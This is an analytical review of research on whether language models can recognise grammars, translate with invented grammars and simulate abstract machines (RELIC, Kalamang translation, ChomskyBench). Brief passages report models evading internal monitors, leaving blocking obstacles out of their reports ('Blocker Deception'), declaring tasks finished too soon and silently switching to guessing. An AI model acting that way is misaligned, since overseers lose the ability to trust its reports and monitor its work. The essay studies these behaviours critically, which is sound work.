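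RELIC misstates the result for linear chains. Petty and colleagues write that transformers with linearly many steps "are in" NC¹, which would make NC¹ an upper limit on their power. Merrill and Sabharwal prove NC¹ as a lower limit, by showing that these transformers can solve some of the hardest problems in that class. Their upper limit is far higher, at roughly quadratic time and linear memory. If the RELIC version were true, every polynomial-time problem would be in NC¹, because adding enough blanks to the input turns any such problem into one solvable in linear time. The slip does not affect the experiment, which depends only on the claim that long strings require long chains.

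### How many steps the theory requires

For that claim, Petty and colleagues put the number of steps for G rules and a string of length n at no less than the order of G · n^1.7 and no more than the order of G · n^6. They cite Merrill and Sabharwal's theorems but do not show the derivation, and neither formula follows directly from the theorems.

The lower bound rests on a theorem that an ordinary computer can reproduce a chain of t tokens in about t² + n² steps. If recognition takes more than n² steps on a computer, the chain must be at least about as long as the square root of the number of steps. A cubic running time would give n^1.5, and the fastest known algorithm, which takes about n^2.37 steps, would give about n^1.2. Neither is n^1.7, and the square root would apply to the factor G as well. More importantly, no one has proved that recognition needs even quadratic time. Merrill and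 Sabharwal prove that linear chains are not enough for all context-free languages unless a computer can parse those languages in roughly quadratic time.

The exponent of 6 probably comes from squaring the cubic running time, which is a standard allowance for moving an algorithm from an ordinary computer to a Turing machine. This would also square G. In any case, the argument about o3 depends on the lower bound, since an upper bound only shows that a chain of that length would be enough.

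The exact exponent makes little difference to the argument. Going from 10 symbols to 50 would multiply the number of tokens by about 15 under n^1.7 growth and by 5 under linear growth, but the models' counts fell. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* cites recent work that calculates the minimum length of a chain of thought for several algorithmic problems. A similar result for grammars in the prompt would give the first premise stronger support.

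### Computation that leaves no tokens

One token may cover many steps of the algorithm, because the network does a great deal of arithmetic for each token and a single layer can compare one symbol with many rules at once. The CYK table for 50 symbols has 1,275 entries. If a model could work out each entry without writing down the rule checks, and wrote only the result at about 20 tokens per entry, the whole table would take about 25,000 tokens. It is unknown whether any current model can do this, but if one could, the token count would fall far below the number of rule checks without any loss of correctness.

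Jerad and colleagues prove that a different kind of transformer can recognise any context-free language without a written chain. It runs a block of its layers repeatedly, and the number of repetitions grows with the logarithm of the string length N. It also receives about N⁶ blank padding symbols after the string, which carry no information but give it more positions to compute in.

The proof works by repeatedly cutting parse trees into smaller pieces. Every tree has a node whose removal leaves pieces no more than half the size of the original, so a logarithmic number of rounds reduces the tree to single steps. Some pieces are spans with a gap in the middle, where another piece was. There are about N⁴ of these, since each has two outer ends and two inner ones, and about N² ways to cut each of them, which gives about N⁶ combinations.

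For 50 symbols, N⁶ is about 16 billion, so the general construction is impractical. If no string has more than one parse tree, about N³ padding symbols are enough (125,000 for 50 symbols, ignoring constant factors), although the network has to repeat its layers more often. If every rule also has at most one nonterminal on its right-hand side, N² padding symbols are enough.

Jerad and colleagues also trained small networks on six recognition tasks. Looping raised the best accuracy from 67% to 75% for true formulas with the operators written last, and from 90% to 94% for strings of a's followed by equally many b's. For palindromes, looping alone did not help, but looping with padding raised accuracy from 68% to 72%. Evidently, a network does not always learn a method it can represent. The theorems apply to a fixed grammar, with a separate network for each language, so they do not show that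 one looped network could handle all of RELIC.

Some commercial models may now loop, which affects how their token counts should be interpreted. According to the design company ZURB, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, uses "opaque recurrence" to repeat part of its reasoning internally instead of writing it out. ZURB is a secondary source and openly critical of the release. If ZURB is right, a low token count from this model would be much weaker evidence about its method than a low count from a model that has to write out its steps. Nothing published suggests that o3 or o4-mini worked this way.

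#### Does the written reasoning reflect the computation?

The comparison with the GPT-4.1 models also assumes that their visible reasoning shows how they reached their answers. Petty and colleagues think this is likely, but recent evidence is limited and indirect. ZURB quotes OpenAI as acknowledging that GPT-6 Astra's monitorability "has decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol" and that the model "can sometimes evade our internal monitors".

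Monitorability is how well someone reading a model's output can detect misbehaviour. It overlaps with faithfulness, which is whether the written reasoning reflects the computation behind the answer. But a model could describe its parsing accurately and still leave out something a monitor was looking for. The evidence also comes from very different tests of a much later model. It gives some reason to trust the written reasoning of new models less, but it does not show that Petty and colleagues misread the GPT-4.1 responses.

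OpenAI is better placed than outsiders to test RELIC's conclusion directly, because it could run o3 on the same strings and classify its hidden reasoning. OpenAI says in its GPT-6 Astra system card that it monitors the model's full activity inside the company, including its chains of thought. It reports in a separate safety overview that it has also added misalignment monitoring to all tool-using work by outside customers.

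### Other reasons for a falling count

Even if every step took a token, the bounds would describe the worst case, and many strings are easier. How much easier depends on how densely the rules cover the possible pairs of nonterminals. A random grammar with 100 nonterminals and 500 nonlexical rules has 10,000 ordered pairs of nonterminals, so each pair appears on the right-hand side of 0.05 rules on average. If a terminal typically comes from 1.5 nonterminals, two neighbouring symbols in a random string form about 2.25 pairs, and their table entry contains about 0.11 nonterminals on average. Most entries for two symbols are therefore empty, and entries for longer spans are even more likely to be empty. A model could reject a long random string after checking each pair of neighbours and following up the few that combine.

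With 50 nonterminals and the same number of nonlexical rules, 500, each pair of nonterminals appears in an average of 0.2 rules. If each terminal comes from three nonterminals, the table entry for two neighbours contains about 1.8 nonterminals, and the table fills up as the spans get longer. A correct method therefore has far less to do in the first grammar, even though both have 500 of these rules. This may explain some of the large differences in difficulty between RELIC grammars of similar size, but nobody has checked.

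Easy strings can't fully explain the falling token counts. Checking every pair of neighbouring symbols takes more tokens for a longer string, unless the model does it without writing it out. A valid shortcut for rejecting strings would also never reject one that the grammar generates. Both reasoning models did worse on strings the grammar generates than on those it doesn't, and their overall accuracy fell towards chance. Many of their "no" answers on long strings were therefore wrong, and a valid shortcut could not have produced those errors.

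A mistake can also end a response early. In one of the published responses from the small DeepSeek model, a wrong inference about the second symbol led straight to a "no". If o3 made similar mistakes, its responses would be shorter than the correct method requires, even without guessing. But if each step has the same small chance of a mistake that ends the response, the average length should rise and then level off as strings get longer. For the average to fall, mistakes would have to come earlier in longer strings, which is possible, or the model would have to change its approach.

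The published curves average all strings of a given length, without separating positive from negative ones. All strings of length one are negative and easy to reject, so part of the early rise may come from the changing mix of strings. Separate curves would be more useful, because a written derivation of a positive string must get longer with the string. If correct "yes" answers used fewer and fewer tokens as strings got longer, easy rejections could not be the reason.

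The graphs also include a steep cubic curve for the expected number of tokens. Petty and colleagues fitted it only to the points before each model's peak. For gpt-4.1-nano, whose peak appears to be at four symbols, this leaves about four points, and a general cubic can pass through any four points exactly. The curve extrapolates cubic growth from those points and doesn't measure how many tokens the model would have needed, so the size of the gap between the two curves means little.

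### Could the models have continued?

The token counts do not establish that a model could have done the work when it stopped. It may have stopped because the remaining work would not fit in its response, or because it would make too many mistakes to gain anything by continuing. The term "quiet quitting" nonetheless suggests that the model could have done the work, and Petty and colleagues make this explicit when they write that the best reasoning models "could succeed" at the hard tasks with better strategies.

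The limit on response length is a constraint for the longest strings. GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, can write at most 128,000 tokens in one response, according to a review by the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026). A naive table for a 50-symbol string and 500 rules requires 10.4 million rule checks, so the model would have to complete about 81 per token. Indexing the rules by their right-hand sides removes most of these checks, because the model then looks up only the pairs that occur. The table below assumes that a model using such an index writes an average of 30 tokens for each split point. This is a guess at the length of a short line of working, and a model that skipped empty entries would need fewer.

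| String length | Split points | Naive checks, 500 rules | Tokens at 30 per split point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 10,000 | 600 |
| 10 | 165 | 82,500 | 4,950 |
| 12 | 286 | 143,000 | 8,580 |
| 20 | 1,330 | 665,000 | 39,900 |
| 30 | 4,495 | 2.2 million | 134,850 |
| 50 | 20,825 | 10.4 million | 624,750 |

On this assumption, a limit of 128,000 tokens is enough for strings of up to 29 symbols, and a model would have to use some other method for longer ones. But o3's token count apparently peaked at 12 symbols, with about nine-tenths of its limit unused, so the limit does not explain why the count began to fall there.

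A softer limit, such as a trained preference for short answers, might explain why the models stopped early. Developers have reasons to train models not to write more than a question seems to need, and OpenAI's reasoning models have a setting for how much effort to use. Petty and colleagues list no such setting, so o3 and o4-mini presumably ran at the default. The form of the question may matter too, since a guess takes very few tokens and is right half the time. A model that prefers short answers could then stop early on strings it could handle. From the outside, this would look the same as stopping because the method had failed.

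To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers could make the models keep working by raising the effort setting and requiring a completed table before the answer, then measure accuracy on strings just past the peak. If accuracy rises along with the token count, the models had been stopping too soon. If they write much more and still do no better than chance, they could not carry out the method reliably at that length. The table-filling experiment by Zanzotto, Ranaldi and Satta suggests the second outcome for the models they tested, which did badly even with a very simple grammar, but it was not designed to compare voluntary and enforced effort.

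Using a program to count the non-empty entries in each string's table would improve the test, because this count measures the work required better than the string's length does. If token counts rise with the number of entries, the models are probably responding to real differences in difficulty. The prompt could also allow "I don't know" as an answer. If a model often gave that answer for long strings, its change of method would at least be visible.

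### Reasoning that goes on too long

Other models have the opposite problem. Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player uses arithmetic to reach a target from given numbers. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to make 0.3 from 1, 5, 6, 8 and 9. After several attempts, it offered an expression equal to 0.6 but gave the result as 0.3.

The main experiment used five open-weight models: three sizes of Qwen3, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.2. The puzzles had between three and eight numbers. With ordinary instructions, the models almost never reported that they could not solve a puzzle, even though Qwen3-8B got more than 65% of the hardest ones wrong. Explicitly inviting them to give up made only some models more likely to do so, and gpt-oss-120b still never gave up. Between 57% and 68% of the failed attempts were what the researchers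 call specious reasoning, working that looks coherent but contains an error such as a miscalculation or a number used twice. In most of the others, the model kept proposing new combinations without end.

The researchers then examined Qwen3-32B more closely. They counted a puzzle as beyond the model if it succeeded in at most half of its attempts. By this standard, the model was overconfident in 20% of cases and gave up too readily in 3.4%. Its overconfident attempts used two to three times as many tokens as its refusals. The standard is rather strict, because it counts an attempt as overconfident even if the model had a 40% chance of success, when many users would want it to try. Still, the results show that although a far too low token count can be grounds for suspicion, a high one is not evidence of a sound method, because it may come from a long and useless search.

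The difference from RELIC probably has something to do with the kind of answer each task requires. RELIC asks for a yes or no, so a guess is often right and looks the same as a worked-out answer. Countdown requires an expression that anyone can check, and a guess is almost always wrong, so a model gains little by stopping early and guessing. The two studies also tested different models, and nobody appears to have given the same models both tasks and compared how their token counts change with difficulty.

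Guan and colleagues tried to train models to stop at the right time. Their method gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. If a model has a probability p of being right, answering earns an average reward of 2p − 1, so it should answer only when p is above one half. At first, models refuse too rarely to learn much from refusals, so the researchers turned failed attempts into examples of refusal. They kept the reasoning but replaced the final answer with an admission of failure and a summary of the progress made. They report that futile reasoning fell from 65.5% to 7.0% for Qwen3-8B and from 78.6% to 1.0% for Qwen3-14B.

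The same rewards would do little to discourage guessing in RELIC, because a coin flip on a balanced yes-or-no question scores 0 on average, the same as a refusal. Refusing would score better than guessing only if the penalty for a wrong answer were larger.

The same model can also both stop too early and go on too long. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers of these models complained both of unproductive loops and of the models declaring tasks finished too soon. These complaints are anecdotal, and OpenAI believes some reviewers missed last-minute improvements.

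### Obstacles that go unmentioned

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports a related problem in the same models. In two tests, they failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. They scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests. Additional instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception".

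In both cases a user receives an answer or a piece of work without learning that something went wrong. In OpenAI's tests, the obstacle is outside the model, and an evaluator can confirm that the file was missing and that the final report left this out. In RELIC, the supposed obstacle is the difficulty of the problem. The researchers had to infer from token counts that o3 and o4-mini changed their method, and the prompt asked only for a yes or no, not an explanation. OpenAI's result therefore shows that current models can leave out important facts about their work, but not that GPT-6.2 Astra would switch to guessing on a long string. An instruction to report missing files also would not necessarily make a model disclose that it had guessed.

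## Translation between invented languages as a stand-in for rare ones

Petty and colleagues proposed grammar recognition as a substitute for tasks such as translating into a rare language with the help of a grammar book. The two tasks are quite different, because a translator has to produce a whole sentence and RELIC requires only a yes or no. In April 2026, Petty, Goe and Linzen built a closer substitute, in which a model translates between two invented languages using rules in the prompt. Other researchers have studied translation into rare languages directly, so this is a good case for examining how much we can learn about an uncheckable task from a checkable one.

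### Learning Kalamang from a book

About 130 people speak Kalamang, most of them on an island off the coast of West Papua in Indonesia. Very little text exists in the language, but the linguist Eline Visser has published a dictionary and a 500-page grammar. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) put such materials into models' prompts and asked for translations between Kalamang and English. The models had some success but did worse than a person who did not speak Kalamang and worked from the same materials. More than half of the world's languages have both a grammar and a dictionary, so a method that worked for Kalamang could help with thousands of others.

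The quality of the translations is hard to judge. The original test had only 50 short sentences in each direction. When Google's Gemini team later collected human ratings, the rater was the non-speaker who had produced the human translations, and so was also grading their own work. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) criticised both choices in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, but could not feasibly recruit proficient speakers either. They relied on chrF++, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short sequences of characters and words it shares with a reference translation.

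They asked which part of the book the models used. To find out, they separated the example sentences and word pairs, which make up less than a fifth of the text, from the grammatical explanations, and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024.

| Material in the prompt | chrF++ into Kalamang | chrF++ into English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Word list only | 29.1 | 27.9 |
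| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The examples alone did as well as the whole book for translation into English. The whole book was 3.6 points better for translation into Kalamang, but Aycock and colleagues attribute this to vocabulary. The book's explanations contain many Kalamang words, including 35% of the distinct words needed for the test translations. Across 17 prompts, the share of these needed words that appeared in the prompt accounted for 84% of the variation in scores into Kalamang and 87% into English. A regression on 17 prompts can't rule out a small benefit from the explanations, but it leaves little variation for them to account for.

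Nepali and Guarani, which have more speakers and some presence in training data, gave similar results. Adding the complete Guarani book lowered Gemini's score for translation into Guarani from 26.6 to 22.2. According to *Prompt and circumstance* (2025), Court and Elsner found in 2024 that grammar passages did not help even when people had checked that they were relevant.

The form of the explanations may be part of the problem, since Visser wrote for linguists, not learners. Aycock and colleagues also tried a structured list of grammatical features, such as whether the language has articles. Adding the list to the examples gave the best results when Gemini labeled the parts of Kalamang words or told real sentences from scrambled ones, although the gains were small. The list did not consistently improve translation.

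### Grammars that generate two languages

A synchronous context-free grammar has two right-hand sides for each rule, one for each language. Petty, Goe and Linzen illustrate this with a fragment of English and Japanese:

```
S  -> < NP VP ,   NP VP >
VP -> < VB NP ,   NP VB >
NP -> < I ,       watashi wa >
NP -> < the box , hako wo >
VB -> < open ,    akemasu >
```

A derivation starts with a pair of S symbols, and each step expands matching nonterminals on both sides:

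```
< S ,              S >
< NP VP ,          NP VP >
< I VP ,           watashi wa VP >
< I VB NP ,        watashi wa NP VB >
< I open NP ,      watashi wa NP akemasu >
< I open the box , watashi wa hako wo akemasu >
```

The rule for VP changes the word order by putting the verb before its object in English and after it in Japanese. To translate, a model can find a derivation of the English sentence using the left-hand versions of the rules, then apply the right-hand versions of the same rules. Finding the derivation is the same work as in recognition, except that a derivation is guaranteed to exist.

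This small grammar also pairs "the box open I" with "hako wo watashi wa akemasu", because it does not distinguish subjects from objects. The grammars in the experiment have separate symbols for the two, and rules for adjectives, articles and clauses inside other clauses. Nesting clauses can make a sentence as long as the experimenter likes. A program invents all the words, so one verb might be "rofxew" in the first language and "tuvrol" in the second. It generates each sentence together with its translation, and a model's answer counts as correct only if it matches that translation exactly.

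### Vocabulary size and sentence length

The researchers planned grammars of 25 to 10,000 rules and sentences of 3 to 50 words. They tested three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, and three of Google's Gemma 3, with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters. The paper covers no later models, so its figures may understate what models of late 2026 can do. In the first experiment, the source language used English word order (subject, verb, object) and the target language put the verb last. The table gives the percentage of exact matches, followed by the chrF++ score.

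| Rules | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 96.7 / 99.8 | 97.5 / 99.7 | 4.6 / 85.6 |
| 117 | 97.9 / 99.8 | 94.6 / 99.4 | 2.9 / 81.0 |
| 837 | 91.2 / 99.2 | 57.5 / 94.0 | 0.8 / 48.7 |
| 4,037 | 75.0 / 97.0 | 8.3 / 65.3 | 0.0 / 20.9 |
| 8,037 | 48.7 / 90.9 | 1.3 / 44.3 | 0.0 / 15.8 |

The Gemma models did not translate any sentence exactly in this experiment. Sentence length mattered less than grammar size. GPT-5's accuracy, averaged over all the grammars, fell from 95.0% on sentences of about 5 words to 73.4% on the longest sentences, which had around 36 words.

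"Grammar size" here seems to mean mostly vocabulary. Every size in the table is a round number plus 37, which suggests that the number of words grew while the rules for building sentences stayed the same. In another experiment, both languages had the same word order, so a model could translate by replacing each word with its partner. GPT-5's accuracy still fell from 99.6% with 46 rules to 24.6% with 8,026. Much of the difficulty must therefore lie in finding the right entries in a list of thousands. In RELIC, by contrast, the number of nonlexical rules best predicted the fall in accuracy. Larger vocabularies and more nonlexical rules test different skills, although both papers describe the result as an effect of grammar size.

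The exact percentages also need some caution, and comparisons within one experiment are safer than comparisons between experiments. The word-order experiment used the same combination of languages and script as the first, with almost the same number of rules, but GPT-5 scored 21.2% on the largest grammars, compared with 48.7% in the first. The reported fractions fit a sample of 240 sentences per grammar size, which would give a margin of about six points, too small for chance in the choice of sentences to explain the gap. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

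### Word order, verb endings and script

Petty, Goe and Linzen's finding that word order made no real difference holds for GPT-5 but not for the weaker models. With 46 rules, GPT-5 translated 99.6% of sentences correctly when the order stayed the same, 96.3% when the verb moved to the end, and 98.3% when the target language used the very rare order of object, verb, subject. The weaker models could look up words but could not apply the rules for arranging them. GPT-5-nano scored 89.2%, 12.1% and 8.3% in the same three conditions, although about 80% of its reordered translations contained exactly the right words. Gemma 3 12B fell from 37.1% to zero with either change in order.

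The next experiment added verb endings that agree with the subject, like the "-s" in "she opens". GPT-5 did best when neither language had these endings, with 99.6% accuracy on the smallest grammars. Its accuracy there was 40.0% when only the source language had them, 40.8% when only the target language did, and 44.6% when both did. On large grammars, accuracy was lowest when only the target language had the endings, at 24.6%. In that condition, the researchers accepted any of the possible verb forms, whether or not it agreed with the subject.

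These figures look odd for a model that makes almost no mistakes without the endings. GPT-5-mini is much weaker on large vocabularies, yet when only the source language had endings, it got the same scores as GPT-5 on the four smallest grammar sizes (40.0%, 42.1%, 42.1% and 31.2%). Identical scores would be surprising if the difficulty lay in the models, but they could arise if the prompt lacked the information needed to determine the expected answer for many sentences, or if both models misread the grammar in the same way. Until someone checks for these problems, the experiment is weak evidence that verb endings are hard for language models.

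Changing the script had a modest effect on GPT-5 in most cases. With a grammar of 4,026 rules, its accuracy was 54.6% for words in Latin letters, 45.0% with accents added, 43.8% in Cyrillic and 37.5% in Hebrew. But when the Hebrew words included vowel marks, every model scored zero at every grammar size and sentence length. Petty, Goe and Linzen attribute this to how rarely such text appears in training data, and conclude that an unfamiliar script can make a model fail even when it has worked out the right structure.

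That may be so, but the cause could also be technical. Computers can store the marks on a Hebrew letter in more than one order without changing how the letter looks, and an exact comparison treats these versions as different. The paper does not report ruling this out. On the smallest grammars, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini had nearly the same chrF++ score for this script (49.6 and 49.4), which would fit a shared cause outside the models' translation ability.

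### The kinds of error

GPT-5's most common mistakes were choosing the wrong word from the target vocabulary, leaving a source word untranslated, and omitting words. Petty, Goe and Linzen call the first kind a recall error and compare it to translating "cat" into French as "chien" (dog). In the script experiments, GPT-5 also invented words that were in neither vocabulary and produced letters from the wrong alphabet. Translations with all the right words in the wrong order were less common.

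A user who does not know the target language could notice some of these mistakes, such as an untranslated word or a letter from another alphabet. But a recall error leaves a normal-looking sentence with a different meaning, and the user would have to look up every word to find the mistake.

### What overlap scores miss

In the invented languages, chrF++ was much higher than the share of correct translations, and the gap grew as the task became harder. On the largest grammars, GPT-5 had a chrF++ score of 90.9 but translated fewer than half of the sentences correctly. This gap alone does not make chrF++ wrong, because the two scores measure different things. A model that gets each word right 95% of the time, independently, will translate only 46% of 15-word sentences without a mistake, but many of its other translations may still be useful.

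The more serious problem is that models with similar overlap scores can differ greatly in how many translations they get right. In the first experiment, GPT-5-nano scored 85.6 on the smallest grammars, but only 4.6% of its translations were correct. In the word-order experiment, with 6,026 rules and a verb-final target language, GPT-5 scored 85.9, and 33.8% of its translations were correct.

chrF++ is especially insensitive to grammar. When the target language put the verb last, GPT-5-nano's exact-match accuracy on the smallest grammars was 77 points lower than when the order stayed the same, but its chrF++ score was only 14 points lower. Kalamang also puts the verb after its object, so a model that used the book's explanations to order its words correctly might gain only a few chrF++ points, and even fewer if many of the words were wrong. Aycock and colleagues' finding that the explanations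 add almost nothing may therefore be partly due to their use of chrF++. It cannot be entirely due to the score, because the explanations also did badly when the task was to label the parts of Kalamang words. Gemini labelled 21.0% of the parts correctly with the explanations alone and 45.4% with the examples alone.

For real languages, chrF++ can also score a correct translation too low because it uses different words from the reference, so the table above cannot be used to convert a Kalamang score into a percentage of correct translations. *Speaking of Language* (2026) describes later work by Hus and Anastasopoulos on 16 languages, and calls translations into English with chrF++ scores between 25 and 55 "almost usable". Without readers who know the source language, it is hard to tell from such a range how often the meaning is right.

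Some researchers now also train models on these scores. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) rewarded two small models for translations with high chrF, a version of the score that ignores whole words. The prompts contained dictionary entries, example sentences and, where available, grammar passages. Qwen3-4B's average score on five languages absent from this training, including Kalamang, rose from 18 to 27. Ordinary training on correct translations instead lowered it to 9. The model evidently learned something from the reward that carries over to new languages. But the researchers measured success with the same score they had rewarded, and the prompts mixed all three kinds of material, so the result does not show that the model learned to apply grammar rules. Testing the trained model on invented languages,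 with exact answers, would help to show whether it did.

### Do the results carry over?

Petty, Goe and Linzen present their results as evidence against the conclusion of Aycock and colleagues, because the models they tested translated from rules alone, with no example sentences. The two studies disagree less than this suggests, since the invented grammars contain a complete bilingual dictionary in the form of rules, and a word list also helped with Kalamang. A dictionary is not enough when the word order changes, so GPT-5's success in those cases shows that it can apply formal rules for arranging words, but not that it could extract such rules from 500 pages of prose. The two studies had no models in common, so scores on the real and invented tasks can't be compared even roughly.

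Translating between invented languages is easier than real translation in some ways and harder in others. Petty, Goe and Linzen call it an upper bound on one component of real translation, the ability to carry out clean symbolic rules. Their grammars leave out most ambiguity, words without an equivalent, and choices that depend on context. But they also remove the clues that meaning provides. A model that knows the words for "dog", "fish" and "bite" can guess who bit whom without any grammar. *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (2025) makes a similar point about translation into a well-known language, where the model can build a sensible sentence from the meanings of the source words. The invented languages offer no such clues, so a model could fail to translate between them and still produce useful translations of real ones.

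More recent work on real languages gives the proxy some indirect support. In *Reasoning over Grammar*, Pei, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models of several sizes translate into English from Xibe, which has about 30,000 speakers in northwest China, and Chintang, which has about 5,000 in Nepal. One prompt listed the relevant dictionary entries and grammar rules. Another arranged the same rules as a step-by-step analysis of the sentence, working up from single words to larger phrases and leaving blanks for the model to fill in with meanings. The step-by-step version improved most results, by up to 11.9 chrF points for Chintang, though results for the smallest Gemma model were mixed.

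The analysis came from treebanks, collections of sentences with their grammatical structure marked, so it showed the model which words belonged together. When Pei and colleagues trained models to write such analyses themselves, the models learned the format but often filled it with errors, and the gains were smaller and less consistent. This resembles the difficulty in RELIC, where models could describe how to build a derivation but often failed to build one. The comparison is only qualitative, because Pei and colleagues didn't test the same models on a formal parsing task.

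*Making Large Language Models Speak Tulu* (2026) reports a drop of 47 percentage points when the prompt contained incorrect grammar for Tulu, another language with little training data. Correct grammar documentation helped by 8 to 22 points, depending on the model. The large drop shows that the models used the rules, but it is a poor measure of how much correct rules help, since a wrong rule can spoil a sentence that the model would otherwise have got right.

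The evidence that RELIC predicts performance on other tasks is less direct. Models that do well on it also tend to do well on four general benchmarks, but general ability alone could explain this. None of the four involves translation, and Petty and colleagues give no correlation coefficients. The result may also depend on how they measured RELIC performance, which was by the longest strings on which each model reliably did better than its own minimum accuracy. By overall accuracy, gpt-4.1-mini beat the larger and generally stronger gpt-4.1 by more than nine points.

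A stronger test would have the same models translate both an invented language and a real one that is rare in training data but has speakers who could judge the translations. Researchers could then test predictions that don't follow from general ability alone. For example, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini were almost equal with small invented vocabularies, but at 4,037 rules GPT-5 was right 75.0% of the time and GPT-5-mini 8.3%. If this pattern holds for real languages, the two should translate a rare language about equally well when the prompt contains only the dictionary entries for the sentence, and GPT-5 should do much better when it contains the whole dictionary. If GPT-5 leads by the same amount in both cases, the invented task adds nothing to what general benchmarks already predict.

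Another test would be to train one copy of a model on invented grammars, give a second copy the same amount of unrelated training, and compare their translations of a real language. If speakers of that language found the first copy's translations better, that would be evidence that learning invented grammars and translating real languages draw on a shared skill.

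## ChomskyBench: simulating abstract machines step by step

RELIC and the translation experiments use only context-free grammars, and both let the model choose its own method. ChomskyBench, which Dong and colleagues present in *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (April 2026), also covers simpler and more complex languages. In many of its questions, which describe a machine, the model must give details of how the machine runs as well as the final answer. Dong and colleagues argue that models understand such machines but fail to carry out their steps.

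### Four kinds of memory

The linguist Noam Chomsky sorted formal grammars into four levels in the 1950s. Each level corresponds to a type of abstract machine, and the machines differ in how much memory they have and how they can access it.

| Level | Machine | Memory | Example of a language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | finite automaton | a fixed number of states | strings with an even number of a's |
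| Context-free | pushdown automaton | a stack | a's followed by as many b's |
| Context-sensitive | linear-bounded automaton | a tape about as long as the input | a's, then as many b's, then as many c's |
| Recursively enumerable | Turing machine | an unlimited tape | programs that eventually stop |

A machine with two states can track whether the number of a's is even or odd. A machine with a stack can match a's with b's by adding an item for each a and removing one for each b. But this leaves the stack empty, so the machine has no record of how many c's to expect. A machine with a tape can go back and forth, crossing off one a, one b and one c on each pass. Every level includes the languages of the levels above it in the table.

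ChomskyBench divides the context-free level into deterministic and nondeterministic languages. A stack machine can recognize a deterministic language without ever having more than one possible move. The language of even-length palindromes, such as "abba", is nondeterministic because nothing marks the middle of the string, so a machine reading from left to right has to try every possible midpoint.

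The Chomsky hierarchy describes the memory a machine needs to handle strings of every length, not how many steps it takes on a particular string. A Turing machine that stops after five steps may therefore be easier to simulate than a finite automaton reading a hundred symbols.

### Building and checking the tasks

ChomskyBench has 115 tasks: 24 regular, 29 deterministic context-free, 15 nondeterministic context-free, 27 context-sensitive and 20 recursively enumerable. About 15% come from textbooks, and the researchers wrote the rest. In some tasks the model must decide whether a string belongs to a language, and in others it must produce a string that does. A program can generate new instances of each task at any length.

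To check the answers, the five researchers split into two teams. One wrote the specifications and the programs that generate test cases, while the other independently wrote verifiers. They discussed any disagreement and kept a task only if the two programs agreed. The process took about 860 hours of work. This check should catch most wrong answers, but two programs can agree on an answer that the question's wording does not determine. The one task the paper prints in full seems to have this problem.

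### The palindrome machine on "abba"

The task describes a linear-bounded automaton that recognises even-length palindromes on a tape with a $ at each end. The machine marks the first letter (X for a, Y for b), moves to the other end, marks the matching letter there (Z for a, W for b), and returns to repeat the process. The model has to give four things: the number of steps, the final state, the number of X and Y marks, and the number of Z and W marks. The intended run appears to go like this:

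| Steps | Action | Tape afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | mark the first a | $ X b b a $ |
| 2–5 | move right to the end marker and turn back | $ X b b a $ |
| 6 | mark the last a | $ X b b Z $ |
| 7–9 | move left to X, then one cell right | $ X b b Z $ |
| 10 | mark the first b | $ X Y b Z $ |
| 11–12 | move right to Z and turn back | $ X Y b Z $ |
| 13 | mark the second b | $ X Y W Z $ |
| 14–15 | step right from Y, find no unmarked letter, accept | $ X Y W Z $ |

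The answer would then be that the machine accepts after 15 steps, with two marks of each kind. But the printed rules do not produce this run. Two rules conflict when the machine reads an a in state q1. One has it continue to the right, and the other has it mark the letter and turn back. No rule covers reading a Z or a W, so the machine gets stuck at step 12. The machine never accepts "abba", whichever of the conflicting rules a reader chooses.

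The verification code printed with the task resolves the conflict using the direction the machine has been moving, which the rules do not mention. A reader could fill in the missing rules in more than one way. For example, if the machine had to pass the marked letters and reach the end marker before accepting, it would take 17 steps. A model could therefore reason carefully and still give a number that the verifier rejects. The printed version may be abridged, and one example cannot show how common such faults are. If they are common, some of the low scores below reflect faults in the questions rather than in the models' reasoning.

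### Accuracy and pass ratio

Dong and colleagues tested twelve models, all from 2025 or earlier. There seem to be no published results for later models. Each model had one attempt at each task, with no worked examples. The table shows the results for six of the models, in percent.

| Model | Regular | Deterministic context-free | Nondeterministic context-free | Context-sensitive | Recursively enumerable | Overall accuracy | Overall pass ratio |
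|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 33.3 | 20.7 | 28.6 | 25.0 | 21.7 | 27.8 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.7 | 20.7 | 19.0 | 14.3 | 13.0 | 23.5 | 53.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3 | 20.7 | 23.8 | 7.1 | 13.0 | 20.9 | 55.6 |
| GPT-5 | 25.0 | 6.9 | 19.0 | 21.4 | 21.7 | 20.0 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0 | 10.3 | 28.6 | 14.3 | 8.7 | 18.3 | 48.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.8 | 18.3 | 21.9 | 9.1 | 9.5 | 12.5 | 41.9 |

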